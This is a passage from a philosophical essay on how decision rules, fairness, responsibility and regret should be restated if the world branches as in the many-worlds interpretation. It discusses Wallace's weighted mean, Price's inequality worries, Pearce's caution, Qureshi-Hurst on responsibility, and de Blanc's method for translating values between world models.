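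The conflict disappears if the successor still cares about the branches where welfare is 0. But she would have to consider every branch that has ever split from hers. To decide about a pension, she would need to know how people fare on branches that separated before she was born, which she can neither observe nor affect. She could instead treat "having less than my counterparts" as part of her reward, as Wallace suggests for Elga's case of the person who wants variety. But he concedes that decision theory couldn't work if every reward depended in this way on how it came about, because the theory requires the same reward to be available through different acts. Aversion to inequality between branches can therefore be a separate value, but people could rarely find out how to act on it.

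Some judgements about fairness also require a much larger penalty than 0.2. Price compares leaving $1,000 to each of seven children with leaving $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Many people would call the unequal will worse, although no child gets less. If the seven children were instead seven branches of equal weight, the unequal amounts would raise the mean by about $86 and create an average gap of about $24. A person who preferred equality would have to subtract more than 3.5 times the gap from the mean. With a penalty that large, she would also prefer a welfare of 0 on every branch to the gamble between 0 and 11. Children in one family can resent a sibling's larger share or take it as a sign of less love, but people on different branches never meet.

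*Inequality Penalty* argues that if inequality is bad even when it makes nobody worse off, and probability is spread over real worlds, then it is wrong to give someone a present only if a coin lands heads, because one version of the recipient goes without. The post calls the consequences potentially paralysing, but they follow only if the penalty for inequality is large. If a present worth 10 is given in branches with half the total weight, the mean benefit is 5 and the average gap between versions of the recipient is also 5. A person should therefore still give the present unless the penalty is larger than the average gap.

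Some other rules on Kent's list depend on how a particular part of the distribution fares. Under a percentile rule, a person judges an act by the welfare of the successor at, say, the 10th percentile by weight. Under a democratic rule, she imagines her successors voting in proportion to weight. In the example, the lower half prefers the sure 5 and the upper half prefers the gamble, so the vote is tied. Kent compares choosing among these rules to parents deciding whether to divide an estate equally or according to need. He doubts that any formula is uniquely rational for successors, since none is for children.

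Kent acknowledges that the percentile rule can lead to conflicting choices. Suppose someone is paid by the second to stand in a radiation field, and each second kills her on 0.01% of the remaining weight. Each second is a good deal at the 10th percentile. But after an hour she is dead on about 30% of the weight, so by the same rule she should refuse the hour as a whole. Kent replies that the rule works well for separate decisions once a person has fixed the period each decision covers. He adds that people's values change over time, so nobody fully meets Wallace's requirement of consistency. That is true, but people don't usually foresee such a change when they choose, whereas a careful user of the percentile rule can foresee the conflict.

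### Judging by prospects and by results

In a world with one future, people can judge a risky policy by prospects (ex ante), comparing the chances it gives each person, or by results (ex post), comparing how people end up. In *The Multiverse and the Veil*, a talk on choice under uncertainty, Thomas considers two people, Ann and Bob, whose welfare may depend on the toss of a fair coin. The table shows three ways to assign them a welfare of 10 or −1.

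| Policy | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed roles | Ann 10, Bob −1 | Ann 10, Bob −1 |
| Opposite fortunes | Ann 10, Bob −1 | Ann −1, Bob 10 |
| Shared fortunes | Ann 10, Bob 10 | Ann −1, Bob −1 |

Someone who wants equal prospects objects only to fixed roles, while someone who wants equal results also objects to opposite fortunes, because either Ann or Bob always ends up worse off. But if the coin is quantum and both results occur, Ann's even chance of 10 becomes an actual life at 10 on a branch of weight 1/2. Each policy then produces four lives on branches of equal weight, two at 10 and two at −1, so the inequality across all four lives is the same under every policy. To tell the policies apart, a person has to care about who shares a branch with whom, or about which lives continue Ann's and which continue Bob's.

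Thomas gives two principles that would make these differences irrelevant. Under person-based choice, if each person faces the same odds in two situations, the same option is right in both. This treats opposite fortunes and shared fortunes alike. Under statewise impartiality, if two situations differ only in who gets what on each result of the coin, the same option is right in both. This treats fixed roles and opposite fortunes alike.

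Thomas reports a theorem that any theory satisfying both principles is completely determined by what it recommends when nothing is uncertain. To evaluate a gamble, one replaces each possible result with a separate set of people, using more copies for likelier results, and judges the resulting population as if everyone in it existed. Thomas calls this population a multiverse but stresses that this is only a metaphor. One can reach the same verdict from behind a veil of ignorance, by choosing for a single person who might turn out to be Ann or Bob. That person has an even chance of 10 or −1, which gives an expected welfare of 4.5.

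If the world branches, the metaphor is almost literally true, with branch weight replacing the number of copies. Anyone who accepts Thomas's principles should therefore use the same rule for a risk to one person and for a distribution of welfare across branches, which supports Carroll's view that branching changes nothing. This argument doesn't refute Price, because Thomas considers only reasons based on what is good for each person and sets aside the badness of inequality. People who value equality will reject person-based choice if they want equal results, or statewise impartiality if they want equal prospects.

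Papineau and Rowe think that branching can make a lottery fair when it otherwise wouldn't be. Suppose Ann and Bill have a painful illness that lasts a week, and there is one dose of a drug, which would relieve 6 units of pain for Ann or 4 for Bill. If there is one future, Papineau and Rowe would give the dose to Ann. A lottery with a 60% chance for Ann and 40% for Bill would relieve only 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.2 units on average, and Bill gains nothing from having had a chance if he loses. But if the illness lasted a year and a new dose arrived each week, Bill could have the drug in 40% of the weeks and actually be free of pain in them. This would relieve 270.4 units over the year, compared with 312 if Ann got every dose, but the gain in fairness might be worth the loss.

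According to Papineau and Rowe, a quantum lottery is like the year-long case. Bill's successors really are free of pain on branches with a weight of 0.4, so the lottery divides an otherwise indivisible drug. People who believe in branching should therefore sometimes hold a lottery in cases where people who don't believe in it should simply help the person in greater need.

However, in the year-long case, the same Bill who suffers in one week gets relief in another. After the quantum lottery, the Bill without the drug gets no relief at all. Ann's successor on the other branch can also repeat the complaint that Papineau and Rowe imagine her making in a world with one future, and ask what good another Ann's relief does her. Spiekermann (2021), in *Good reasons for losers*, argues that people who lose in lotteries and other random allocations ought to be given a reason. In a branching world,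 one Ann is certain to need such a reason. Papineau and Rowe can offer her a new one only if her counterpart's relief partly counts as hers. They assume that people split, so the two successors share a past self. If the worlds were distinct all along, each Ann either gets the drug or doesn't, and the lottery is no fairer than an ordinary one.

### Splitting the risk of catastrophe

Disasters on very thin branches can dominate a weighted mean. In Kent's example, a bet brings small gains or losses on nearly all the weight but also creates a branch with weight 10⁻²⁵ and utility −10³⁰, which alone lowers the mean by 100,000. In practice, people have to leave out the thinnest branches, and they can't be sure that the result is close to the true mean. Tiny probabilities cause the same problem in a world with one future. A rule that judges a choice by a percentile of its outcomes avoids the problem,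 but at the 1st percentile it would ignore the death of everyone on branches with 0.9% of the total weight.

Catastrophes also raise the question of whether it is better to save part of the weight for certain or to risk all of it. Suppose a government must choose between two policies. One is harmless and the other will kill everyone, and the evidence is evenly balanced about which is fatal. If the government picks one, there is an even chance that nearly all the weight is lost. If it lets a quantum coin decide, each policy takes effect on branches with half the weight, so half is saved whichever policy is fatal. The coin has to be quantum because a method with a fixed answer, such as looking up a digit of π, would select the same policy on almost every branch.

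The expected surviving weight is 1/2 in both cases, so the choice depends on how the value of survival increases with the surviving weight, *s*.

| Value of surviving weight *s* | Picking a policy | Quantum coin | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *s* | 0.5 | 0.5 | Neither |
| √*s* | 0.5 | 0.71 | Coin |
| *s*² | 0.5 | 0.25 | Picking |
| 1 if any weight survives, otherwise 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Coin |

Someone who uses the weighted-mean rule is in the first row and has no reason to prefer the coin. Giving priority to worse-off people within branches doesn't change this, because it only changes the utilities of survival and death. Aversion to inequality between branches counts against the coin. If survival is worth 1 and death 0, the earlier penalty reduces the coin's value from 0.5 to 0.4, while picking a policy still averages 0.5 because the outcome is the same in every branch. Someone would have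 to think that the first part of the surviving weight matters more than the rest to prefer the coin.

People on internet forums have proposed using quantum randomness to make important decisions, such as whether a foundation should invest in an AI company, so that at least one branch is more likely to survive. Randomizing the colour of a house would not help, because the same asteroid or pandemic would threaten both branches. But if a larger decision made the dangers on two branches independent, and each branch had a 50% risk, the chance that at least one survived would rise from 50% to 75%. Supporters compare this to wanting at least one member of a family to survive. Someone might also value a second surviving world less than the first, just as they might value a perfect duplicate of the Mona Lisa less than the original.

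Critics replied that the coin also guarantees a catastrophe on some branches. A person who sees special value in at least one world surviving may also have to see special harm in at least one being destroyed. They also argued that so many branches already exist that another split would almost never determine whether any survive. For example, random molecular motion affects which genes a child inherits, so over centuries different people are born on different branches and make different decisions. The person who made one of the proposals became less enthusiastic after hearing these arguments.

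Randomizing also lowers the expected surviving weight when the evidence favours one policy. Suppose one policy has a 0.6 chance of being harmless and the other has a 0.4 chance. Choosing the safer one gives an expected surviving weight of 0.6. A person who values a surviving weight *s* at √*s* would do best with a quantum device that selects the safer policy on about 69% of the weight. Her expected surviving weight would then be 0.54, a tenth lower, but she would avoid the risk of losing everything.

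Even a person with these values may have little reason to use the device once she considers the other branches. Suppose people survive on other branches with a total weight of 0.5, and the government's branch has a weight of 0.001. If she values the total surviving weight by its square root, the quantum coin gives √0.5005, while picking a policy gives an even chance of √0.501 or √0.5. The coin's advantage is about one eight-thousandth of the difference between saving the whole branch and losing it, compared with about a fifth when she considered that branch alone. The advantage shrinks because almost any smooth way of valuing survival is nearly linear over so small a range.

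The value in the last row of the table isn't smooth, but it amounts to the best-branch rule, so it gives no more guidance than that rule. Anyone who thinks it is worth reducing the weight of the fatal branches from 0.9 to 0.1 cares how much weight the non-fatal branches have.

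## Restating responsibility, caution and regret

A government that picks the safer policy, or a driver who slows down near a school, assumes that the choice affects the outcome. In a blog post, the philosopher Alexander Pruss argues that this assumption fails if every outcome happens on some branch. Total reality is then the same whatever people do, so nobody ever relieves any suffering or adds any joy. Someone who prevents an evil only changes which branch she inhabits. Pruss concludes that the part of ethics concerned with consequences collapses, leaving at most duties about a person's own conduct, such as the duty not to lie.

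### Whether anything one does makes a difference

Pruss thinks that even these duties may not hold, depending on who a person's successors are. Suppose a man is deciding whether to insult or comfort someone who is suffering. If he continues on every branch with a split consciousness, he will do both, whatever he decides. If the people after a branching are new people, he will do neither, because one descendant will give the insult and another the comfort. He does exactly one of the two only if infinitely many minds share his body and each follows a single branch. Pruss isn't sure that such a mind could control which branch it follows, and he notes that this isn't the most prominent version of many worlds.

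The quantum state gives a weight to each thing that happens, and the weights depend on what people are like and what they do. People who claim that total reality stays the same leave out these weights and treat reality as a list of the things that happen. Suppose a nurse who checks labels gives a patient the wrong drug on branches with a total weight of 0.001, while a nurse who doesn't check them does so on branches with a total weight of 0.1. The list includes a poisoned patient and a healthy one either way, but checking makes the weight of the poisoning 100 times smaller. Someone who ignores this difference can hardly tell any two acts apart, which is also the problem with using the worst-branch rule.

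Helping someone on one branch also doesn't cause anyone on another branch to go without help, because branches that have separated cannot react to each other. *Living in Many Worlds* (Yudkowsky 2008) accordingly holds that people's choices influence only the future of their own world. A reader of Pruss's post describes two drowning strangers and two rescuers, each of whom will save one stranger if the other rescuer does nothing. The reader asks what point there is in being the one who does it, since one person will be saved either way. This case doesn't carry over to branches because it depends on a second rescuer who reacts to the first.

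Part of the challenge remains. The Schrödinger equation is deterministic, so the state of the early universe already settled whether there would be a nurse who checks labels and how much weight each result would have. Pruss could say that the nurse was never able to change those weights. But people in a deterministic world with a single future face the same challenge, and the usual answer is that the result still depends on the decision. If the nurse had been someone who didn't check labels, the poisoning would have had more weight.

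David Lewis's view that all possible worlds are real raises a similar worry about indifference, and another reader of Pruss's post had written a defence of Lewis's view. Pruss objected that the defence works only for people who think free will is compatible with determinism, which he does not. The reader was content with that result, because the defence had reduced two problems for Lewis to one.

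Some people think that ethics makes sense only if the present state of the universe could lead to more than one future. Vinding replies that they can't be certain that only one future is possible. If more than one is possible, they have reason to aim for the better one, and if not, they lose nothing by trying. But this reason to act depends on the possibility that the world isn't deterministic. It doesn't establish what they would be responsible for if the Everett interpretation were true.

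### Whether anyone is to blame

Qureshi-Hurst (2024), in *Many worlds and moral responsibility*, argues that a person needs a continuing self and freedom of will and action to be morally responsible, and that the Everett interpretation casts doubt on both. Her essay *Many worlds, many selves* illustrates the two conditions with a family birthday party at which she knocks her grandmother to the floor. If she slipped on a banana skin, she caused the injury but is not to blame for it, whereas she is to blame if she pushed her grandmother in a rage over the last piece of cake. It would also be wrong to punish her for a push by her identical twin, so it matters whether the person we blame is the one who acted.

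Her worry about identity comes from Parfit's cases of division. If neither successor is strictly the woman who divided, neither seems able to answer for what she did. However, we blame people for past acts, and people multiply only toward the future. In *If You Existed in Multiple Universes, How Would You Act In This One?* (Literary Hub, 2019), an extract from one of his books, Sean Carroll notes that each individual can trace her life back to a single earlier person. If a woman pushes her grandmother at noon and branches at one o'clock, both later women remember the push and still have the temper that led to it. Anyone who agrees with Parfit that such continuity is what matters can hold both responsible. If she branches before noon and only one successor pushes, the other is in the position of the innocent twin.

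Qureshi-Hurst (2025) has since proposed that a person in an Everettian world is the story she makes from her memories, desires and experiences. On this narrative view of identity, the push at noon would be part of both later women's stories.

As for freedom, Qureshi-Hurst says we wouldn't blame her for pushing her grandmother if someone had held a gun to her head, and that it seems just as unfair to punish her for acts that the laws of physics determine. Compatibilists, who think people can act freely in a deterministic world, reject this comparison because the gunman makes her act against her wishes. If she pushes her grandmother out of rage, the laws of physics don't override her wishes, because her rage is part of the physical process that leads to the push.

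The physicist Nicolas Gisin thinks branching is a greater threat to freedom than ordinary determinism. He argues in *Are There Quantum Effects Coming from Outside Space-time?* (2010) that in standard quantum physics, free will could influence the probabilities of events, but that it could not do so if all possibilities exist on an equal footing. Since he thinks everyday experience shows that people have free will, he considers this a decisive reason to reject many worlds.

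Stoica (2024), in *Freedom in the Many-Worlds Interpretation*, replies that people would be no freer if chance interfered with their decisions, and that branching doesn't force them to make every choice they can imagine. Suppose Alice is ordering a drink:

a |Alice orders coffee⟩ + b |Alice orders tea⟩

The squared sizes of a and b are the two weights, and Stoica argues that they reflect what she wants. If she wants both drinks, she gets both, on different branches, which he counts as more freedom. If she wants only coffee, b is zero. Stoica therefore rejects Gisin's claim that the possibilities are on an equal footing.

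In practice b is never exactly zero, since the quantum state spreads everywhere. But if Alice wanted only coffee and orders tea, something has probably gone wrong between her wish and her words, such as a freak disturbance in her nerves. This is more like slipping than making a choice. A gentle person has successors on very thin branches who do terrible things, but many of them are no more to blame than someone who slips. It is harder to judge a successor whose wishes the disturbance changed, and who then acted on them deliberately.

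Stoica sets moral responsibility aside. For people who think that a free agent must start a chain of causes herself, he makes the bolder suggestion that the initial conditions of the universe might contain blanks that people fill in when they choose. He admits that physics alone cannot support such metaphysical additions. He also argues that branches provide real alternatives, whereas in a world with one future the options a person didn't take exist nowhere. But responsibility seems to require that a person can refrain from doing wrong, not just that a counterpart does right, and she cannot refrain completely if every wrong she might do occurs on some branch.

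Carroll expects branching to leave rule-based ethical theories unaffected, and suggests that Kant's "universal law" could become a law that holds on all branches. A rule such as "never kill an innocent person" can't require that none of a person's successors ever kills anyone, because nobody could comply. It can still bind each person on her own branch, and forbid her to choose an act that she expects to lead to killing. People with one future are in a similar position, since they can resolve never to kill but can't guarantee that they never will.

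### How much care a small risk calls for

Suppose a driver has a one-in-a-thousand chance of injuring a pedestrian on a trip. If the world branches, the driver is certain to injure a pedestrian on branches with a combined weight of 0.001. David Pearce (2008), in *Quantum Ethics?*, concludes that people should drive "ultracautiously" to minimize the number of branches on which they injure anyone, although every motorist leaves a "trail of mayhem" on low-weight branches. He wants societies to reassess which risks are acceptable, rather than leave this to individuals who believe in many worlds.

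Under the weighted-mean rule, branching makes no difference to how fast the driver should go. Suppose an injury has a disutility of 1,000 and a weight of 0.001, and driving more slowly would halve that weight. The reduction is worth 0.0005 × 1,000 = 0.5, so she should slow down if arriving later has a disutility of 0.2, but not if it has a disutility of 0.8. The calculation is the same if 0.001 is a chance instead of a branch weight.

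Vinding thinks that people should generally be much more careful than they are, but not because of branching. He objects that someone who wants to reduce suffering should minimize expected suffering over all branches, which is different from minimizing the number of branches on which people are injured. Too much caution can also do harm. A driver who takes a sick passenger to hospital at walking pace lowers the weight of the branches with a collision but raises the weight of those where the passenger dies. Vinding also points out that if space is large enough, every accident with even a slight probability already happens somewhere, even without quantum branching. People who don't think a vast universe should change how they drive need a reason to treat branches differently.

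Pearce's stronger point is that people tend to treat remote risks as if they had no chance of happening, and may find it harder to ignore an injury that is certain to happen to somebody. This gives someone who has been rounding small risks down to zero a good reason to take more care, but rounding them down would be a mistake even if the world had only one future.

Someone could still hold that certain harm to a real person is worse than a mere risk of harm. This is Price's worry about his legless twin, except that the pedestrian never agreed to the bet. The driver can account for it as Wallace suggested, by giving the injury a greater disutility. If she doubles it to 2,000, halving the weight of an injury is worth 1 instead of 0.5, so she should slow down even if she gives up 0.8 by arriving later. She still shouldn't slow down if she would lose more than 1 by doing so.

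To decide whether to make this change, she can consider road traffic as a whole. If a million drivers each take a one-in-a-thousand risk, about 1,000 people will almost certainly be hurt, even if there is only one future. Most people accept some such harm in order to have roads. She has a reason to drive more carefully in a branching world if she thinks the near certainty of 1,000 injuries calls for more care than a million separate risks would. But if she thinks each driver should just weigh her own risk against her reasons for driving, the certainty of an injury on a thin branch gives her no new reason to be careful.

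### The careless driver who hits nobody

*Moral luck* describes two drunk drivers who behave identically. Each swerves and hits a kerb, but one kills a pedestrian who was standing there, while the other hits no one. Many people feel that the first driver deserves more blame, but also that both deserve the same, because they differ only in luck.

In a branching world, the two drivers can be successors of one woman who decided to drive home drunk. Suppose she kills someone on branches with a weight of 0.01 and gets home safely on the rest. The successor who gets home safely may tell herself that no harm was done. This is true of her branch, but her decision also led to the death on the other branches. The two successors share that decision, so they seem to deserve the same blame for it. Their obligations now differ, because one has a grieving family to face and perhaps to compensate, while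 the other has nobody on her branch to apologize to. If the worlds were distinct all along, there were always two women, who made matching decisions, and the ordinary puzzle about luck returns.

Blame can't depend only on whether someone dies on some branch, because a sober and attentive driver also has successors who kill. MIT's *The Case for Quantum Morality* asks whether a madman who uses quantum dice to decide whether to kill should be punished in proportion to the number of worlds in which he does so. It notes that people who drive to work might be more likely to kill a pedestrian than he is to kill his target, and nobody punishes them. Replacing the number of worlds with their weight doesn't help, because commuters would still deserve a harsher punishment than the madman. His intention and their good reason for driving have to count as well. The drunk driver is to blame because she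 made a death more likely than it would have been with reasonable care, and had no good reason to. If there were only one future, she would be to blame for the same thing, but she could point out that nobody had died.

### Regret and consolation

Once branches have separated, people in one cannot affect the others. Yudkowsky advises people to regard every world that isn't in their future as they regard the past. Terrible things happened in the twelfth century, but preventing them is not our responsibility. Some readers find this deflating, because even someone who saves the world saves only a small part of reality. But nobody can save the people of the twelfth century either, and that is no reason to neglect those who can still be helped. Pearce, who urges great care about future branches, gives similar advice about unreachable suffering. He thinks that once we are absolutely sure we have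 done everything we can about it, perhaps we should forget that it exists.

Carroll also thinks that branching should change little about how people live. He imagines a philanthropist who offers a physicist $1 million if an electron's spin is "up", in return for $1 if it is "down". The two outcomes have equal weight, so she should accept before the measurement. But suppose the philanthropist arrives after she has seen "down", tells her that her counterpart is receiving $1 million, and asks for the dollar. Carroll says she has no reason to pay or to be happy about the news, because she and her counterpart are now different people.

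Qureshi-Hurst has expressed mixed feelings about such counterparts. In *The Many Worries of Many Worlds* (2023), she recalls telling herself before a job interview, partly in jest, that she would probably get the job in at least one world. She says this wouldn't really reassure her if she failed, because the woman who got it would not feel like her and they would never meet. But in *Many worlds, many selves*, she likes to think that another Emily accepted a job she turned down, and suggests that people facing a hard choice could flip a quantum coin and live both lives.

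Wilberg, who has written a series of essays on the ethics of many worlds, thinks the theory's main implications concern people's feelings and character. In *Misfortune and Many Worlds*, he imagines that lightning paralyses someone because a cosmic ray arrived at a particular spot. On branches with most of the weight, the ray arrived elsewhere and the person's plans are still on track. Wilberg argues that the victim can be sad about the achievements and joys he has lost on his own branch and still take some comfort that they exist on others. If lightning kills someone we love, that person's qualities and experiences likewise continue on other branches. Wilberg compares this to the comfort religious people find in an afterlife, though he grants that it offers no hope of a reunion.

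There are also branches on which the victim does even worse. Wilberg replies that these have less weight than the better ones, so his argument covers only misfortunes that were improbable in the quantum sense. If a patient was going to develop an illness on branches with 90% of the weight whatever she did, she can take little comfort from the others. Wilberg admits that we often don't know how much everyday luck depends on quantum events.

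The opposing view is that if choices stay the same, feelings should too, because by Egan's law everything "adds up to normality". A paralysed man with one future takes little comfort from having had a 99.9% chance of escaping the lightning. If weights only replace chances, a paralysed man in a branching world shouldn't take any more comfort from a weight of 0.999. Wilberg can answer that an unrealized chance contains nobody, whereas the other branches contain people living the life the man had planned. This answer doesn't require a different view about choices, because the weighted mean already counts those people.

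But if feelings followed the weights strictly, they would change far more than Wilberg suggests. The injury would give the victim nothing new to be sad about, because it was always going to happen in branches with a weight of 0.001. Someone who won a quantum lottery would have almost nothing to celebrate, since nearly all her counterparts had lost. Wilberg avoids this by treating the wider perspective as a matter of degree. People develop it through practice, and it leaves room for grief. A person can partly adopt it if she already cares that good lives exist, whoever lives them. If she is grieving for her life with one particular person, she gets much less comfort from the survival of a counterpart she will never meet.

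Regret about a missed opportunity is different from regret about a wrong. Someone who turned down a good job may be glad that a counterpart took it. Discover notes that for every unethical act there is a universe where someone acts morally, but argues that this doesn't make ethics break down. A drunk driver who has killed a pedestrian can truthfully say that on most branches everyone got home. This doesn't excuse her, because she shares the decision she regrets with the successors who got home, and they have reason to regret it too.

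## Checking whether the restated values are still the old ones

By now the patient may have decided, for example, to use the weighted-mean rule, regard both later people as continuing her life, and give a death more disutility because it is certain to happen on some branch. She may still wonder whether these answers restate her old values or replace them. Several rules fit everything she preferred before she heard of branches, so her old preferences can't confirm any one of them. But she can check a proposed restatement for signs that it has changed her values.

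### Five tests

A restatement might have to pass these tests:

- One branch: if acts lead to a single branch each, she ranks them as she did before.
- Ordinary verdicts: she makes the same choices as before in familiar cases, such as whether to have an operation.
- Description: her ranking stays the same if someone describes the same quantum state more finely.
- Time: she doesn't make plans that her successors will foreseeably want to abandon.
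- Use: a person with human knowledge and abilities can follow the rule, at least approximately.

The table applies them to the weighted mean, branch counting, and the inequality-averse rule that subtracts 0.2 times the average gap between branches from the weighted mean.

| Test | Weighted mean | Branch counting | Inequality-averse rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch | Passes | Passes | Passes, because the gap is zero |
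| Ordinary verdicts | Passes | Fails: the treatment is worth 50 instead of 90 | Passes except in close cases |
| Description | Passes, apart from tiny leftover interference | Fails: one act can score −20 or +2.5 | Passes if the description includes every difference in welfare |
| Time | Passes | Fails: an irrelevant split changes −1 to +2.67 | Fails if successors consider only their own branches |
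| Use | Passes about as well as expected utility does | Fails: there is no definite number to count | Fails if successors have to consider every branch |

The treatment cures the patient with weight 0.9 and kills her with weight 0.1. The average gap between the branches is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 100 = 18, so the treatment's value under the inequality-averse rule is 90 − 0.2 × 18 = 86.4. She still accepts it, because she values life with the illness at 80. If she valued that life at 88, she would accept the treatment under the weighted mean and decline it under the inequality-averse rule.

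A finer description can also change this rule's result. Suppose half the weight of the cured branch has a welfare of 90 and the other half 110. The mean is still 90, but the average gap rises to 26.1 and the value falls to about 84.8. The patient can avoid this by using a description that includes every difference in welfare, because further splitting then leaves the gap unchanged. Under branch counting, further splitting can change the result however detailed the description is.

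The inequality-averse rule can pass either the test of time or the test of use, but not both, because successors can reliably keep to the original plan only by considering branches they can never observe.

The weighted mean does best, but one of the tests may be unfair to its rivals. Suppose the patient learns that the world branches, replaces each of her utilities with its cube root, and then takes the weighted mean. She ranks single histories exactly as before, and her new rule also passes the tests of description, time and use. A cure is now worth about 4.64, the illness 4.31 and death 0. Accepting the treatment is therefore worth 0.9 × 4.64 ≈ 4.18, which is less than the illness, so she declines. The only objection to her rule is that it changes an ordinary verdict, and the strength of that objection depends on how much authority such verdicts have.

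### Egan's law

People who defend ordinary verdicts often quote the slogan "It all adds up to normality", which comes from Greg Egan's 1992 science fiction novel *Quarantine*. The slogan became known as Egan's law on LessWrong, an online forum that Yudkowsky founded. According to the LessWrong entry *Egan's law*, a good explanation adds to our understanding without changing what we already know to be true. An older version gives the example that apples didn't stop falling when general relativity replaced Newton's theory.

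Yudkowsky applied the law to branching in *Living in Many Worlds*. If the world branches, it always has, and people formed their habits and plans while living in a branching world. He holds that a person should almost always decide the same way whether an event has a 90% probability or will happen in nine out of ten worlds. The forum's entry also includes a weaker version for ethics, under which moral theories should generally end up explaining why people shouldn't eat babies, rather than why they should.

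*Adding up to normality*, a post that criticizes the law, asks what a theory has to preserve. On a strict reading, every true sentence of ordinary language must have a true counterpart in the theory. "The apple is green", for example, corresponds to a sentence about the light the apple reflects. The post objects that theories sometimes overturn what people think they have observed. Someone who puts a stick in water may report that it is bent, but optics implies that it isn't.

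People on the forum had claimed that Egan's law ruled out any conflict between many worlds and free will. The post's author doesn't claim that there is a conflict, only that the law is a bad argument against one. Commenters replied that a theory only has to preserve appearances, so the stick must still look bent under the theory but need not be bent. The author answered that the law then cannot show that a theory preserves anything beyond appearances.

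The same reply applies to values. The Everett interpretation has to account for the 900 "up" results in 1,000 trials, and for most people's belief that a 10% risk of death is sometimes worth taking. It could explain that belief without implying that it is true.

Insisting in advance that every ordinary verdict must survive also prevents a new picture of the world from correcting a value. Suppose a man believes that dogs feel nothing and sees no harm in beating his. When he learns that dogs feel pain, he should stop, because his verdict depended on a false belief. If he had to keep his ordinary verdicts, he would instead look for a way to restate his values so that the beatings still counted as harmless.

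If the world branches, some verdicts about risk may also depend on a false belief. Price's old reason for ignoring the man with no legs was that the man would probably never exist, and Egan's law can't restore that reason. Price may have other reasons to accept the surgery, but he has to look at them again.

Ordinary verdicts can still serve as evidence. If a rule overturns nearly every familiar choice, the rule is more likely to be wrong than all the choices are. Counting each copy of a life fully does this when it favours postponing almost every benefit. It is also reasonable to ask anyone who proposes a new verdict which fact the old one left out. The patient who takes cube roots can answer that a death is now certain. But if she took square roots for the same reason, the treatment would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 against about 8.94 for the illness, and she would accept it. Learning that the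 world branches may therefore remove a reason for an old verdict without showing how much to change it.

Wallace argues that people usually let science constrain their metaphysics and theories of knowledge, and that quantum mechanics should be no exception. Someone whose view of the passage of time conflicts with special relativity could consistently reject relativity, but few philosophers would. He thinks people who reject successful physics because it conflicts with their philosophical assumptions have a poor record.

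When Wallace says that philosophical assumptions should yield to physics, he is discussing claims about what the world is like and what people can know, which physics can contradict. This doesn't mean that ordinary verdicts should yield too, since no discovery in physics contradicts the patient's preference for being cured. Physics can contradict her belief that the treatment will have only one outcome, and she then has to find out how much of her preference depended on that belief. Wallace's defence of the weighted mean also avoids the charge of circularity, because he derives ordinary verdicts about risk from axioms instead of requiring them at the start.

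### Translating values by matching predictions

De Blanc proposed a more mechanical way to carry values from an old model of the world to a new one. Each model has a finite number of states. For every action, it gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and for every state, the probabilities of what the agent will observe. The method then has three steps:

1. Link each new state to the old states by a set of probabilities, and link each old state to the new states in the same way.
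2. Choose the links so that each model can stand in for the other. To test a link, translate a state into the other model, let that model predict the effect of an action, translate the result back, and compare it with the direct prediction. Compare the predicted observations as well.
3. Give each new state the average utility of the old states linked to it, weighted by the link probabilities.

The mismatch between two predictions is their Kullback–Leibler divergence. If one prediction gives the possible results probabilities p₁, p₂, … and the other gives them q₁, q₂, …, the divergence is the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all results. It is zero only if the predictions are the same. The best links have the smallest total mismatch.

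De Blanc required that the link depend only on the structure of the models, so that relabelling the states makes no difference. This requirement resembles the test of description. He also required that two models with the same structure match state for state, and that nearly identical models match nearly state for state.

De Blanc's example is an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor. It believes the corridor has four squares, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end, or neither. It then learns that there are five. De Blanc's program searched for the best links between the old and new squares from random starting points. In the best of ten runs, it linked each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle square about equally between the two old middle squares. The right end therefore keeps a utility of 1 and every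 other square has 0, as one would expect. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models.

He mentioned the change from classical to quantum physics but did not work it out. As an illustration, the central idea can be applied to the patient's treatment. In her old model, accepting leads from "ready" to "cured" with probability 0.9 and to "dead" with probability 0.1. In the new model, it leads with certainty to a single state, "both", which contains a cured branch of weight 0.9 and a fatal branch of weight 0.1. Suppose the link assigns "both" to "cured" with probability p and to "dead" with probability 1 − p. The mismatch with the old prediction is

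0.9 × ln(0.9/p) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/(1 − p))

This is zero when p = 0.9. The utility of "both" is then 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, the same as under the weighted-mean rule. The same reasoning works for any other preparation of the particle, as long as the old chance of each result equals its weight.

Other ways of setting the link change the value of accepting. If the patient sets p at 0.5 because there are two branches, accepting is worth 50. De Blanc's full criterion can also move p away from 0.9, because it adds up the mismatches from all the old states. In the old model, a cured patient stays cured and a dead one stays dead. The state "both" cannot reproduce this, because it doesn't distinguish cured from dead. Leaving observations aside, this failure adds ln(1/p) + ln(1/(1 − p)) to the mismatch. The total is smallest when p = 1.9/3, or about 0.63, so accepting would be worth about 63 and she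 would decline. The result therefore depends on which predictions she tries to match and how much weight she gives each one.

Even the simple match does not justify the role given to weights. It gives p = 0.9 because the old chance was 0.9. If the patient had wrongly believed that the chance of a cure was 0.7, the match would give p = 0.7 and she would decline, although the cured branch would still have a weight of 0.9. She could correct the chance first, but then she would need a reason to treat observed frequencies as evidence about weights. Since the match starts from her old expectations, its agreement with her old verdicts does not independently support the weighted mean.

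The last step also involves a value judgement. Averaging the old utilities gives "both" the same value as a lottery ticket for a cure or a death. Price could accept the link with p = 0.9 and still deny that a certain cure together with a certain death is worth that much. If he used the inequality-averse rule, he would value "both" at 86.4. Matching predictions cannot settle this disagreement, because the two sides predict the same things.

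A review posted with *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* adds that de Blanc's method doesn't apply to quantum mechanics in general, because a quantum system doesn't just move between definite states with fixed probabilities. The illustration avoids this problem by treating everything after the measurement as one state. The review also considers defining utility directly on the quantum state, as an operator. Operators are the mathematical objects physicists use for quantities such as energy. If the operator assigns 100 to "cured" and 0 to "dead", its average value for the patient's state is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90, and she needs no separate rule for branches. But this kind of average always counts branches in proportion to their weight, so it can't include a penalty for inequality between them. The review also notes that an agent that didn't start out with quantum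 mechanics would still have to work out which operator expressed its old values.

### Valuing the computations that run

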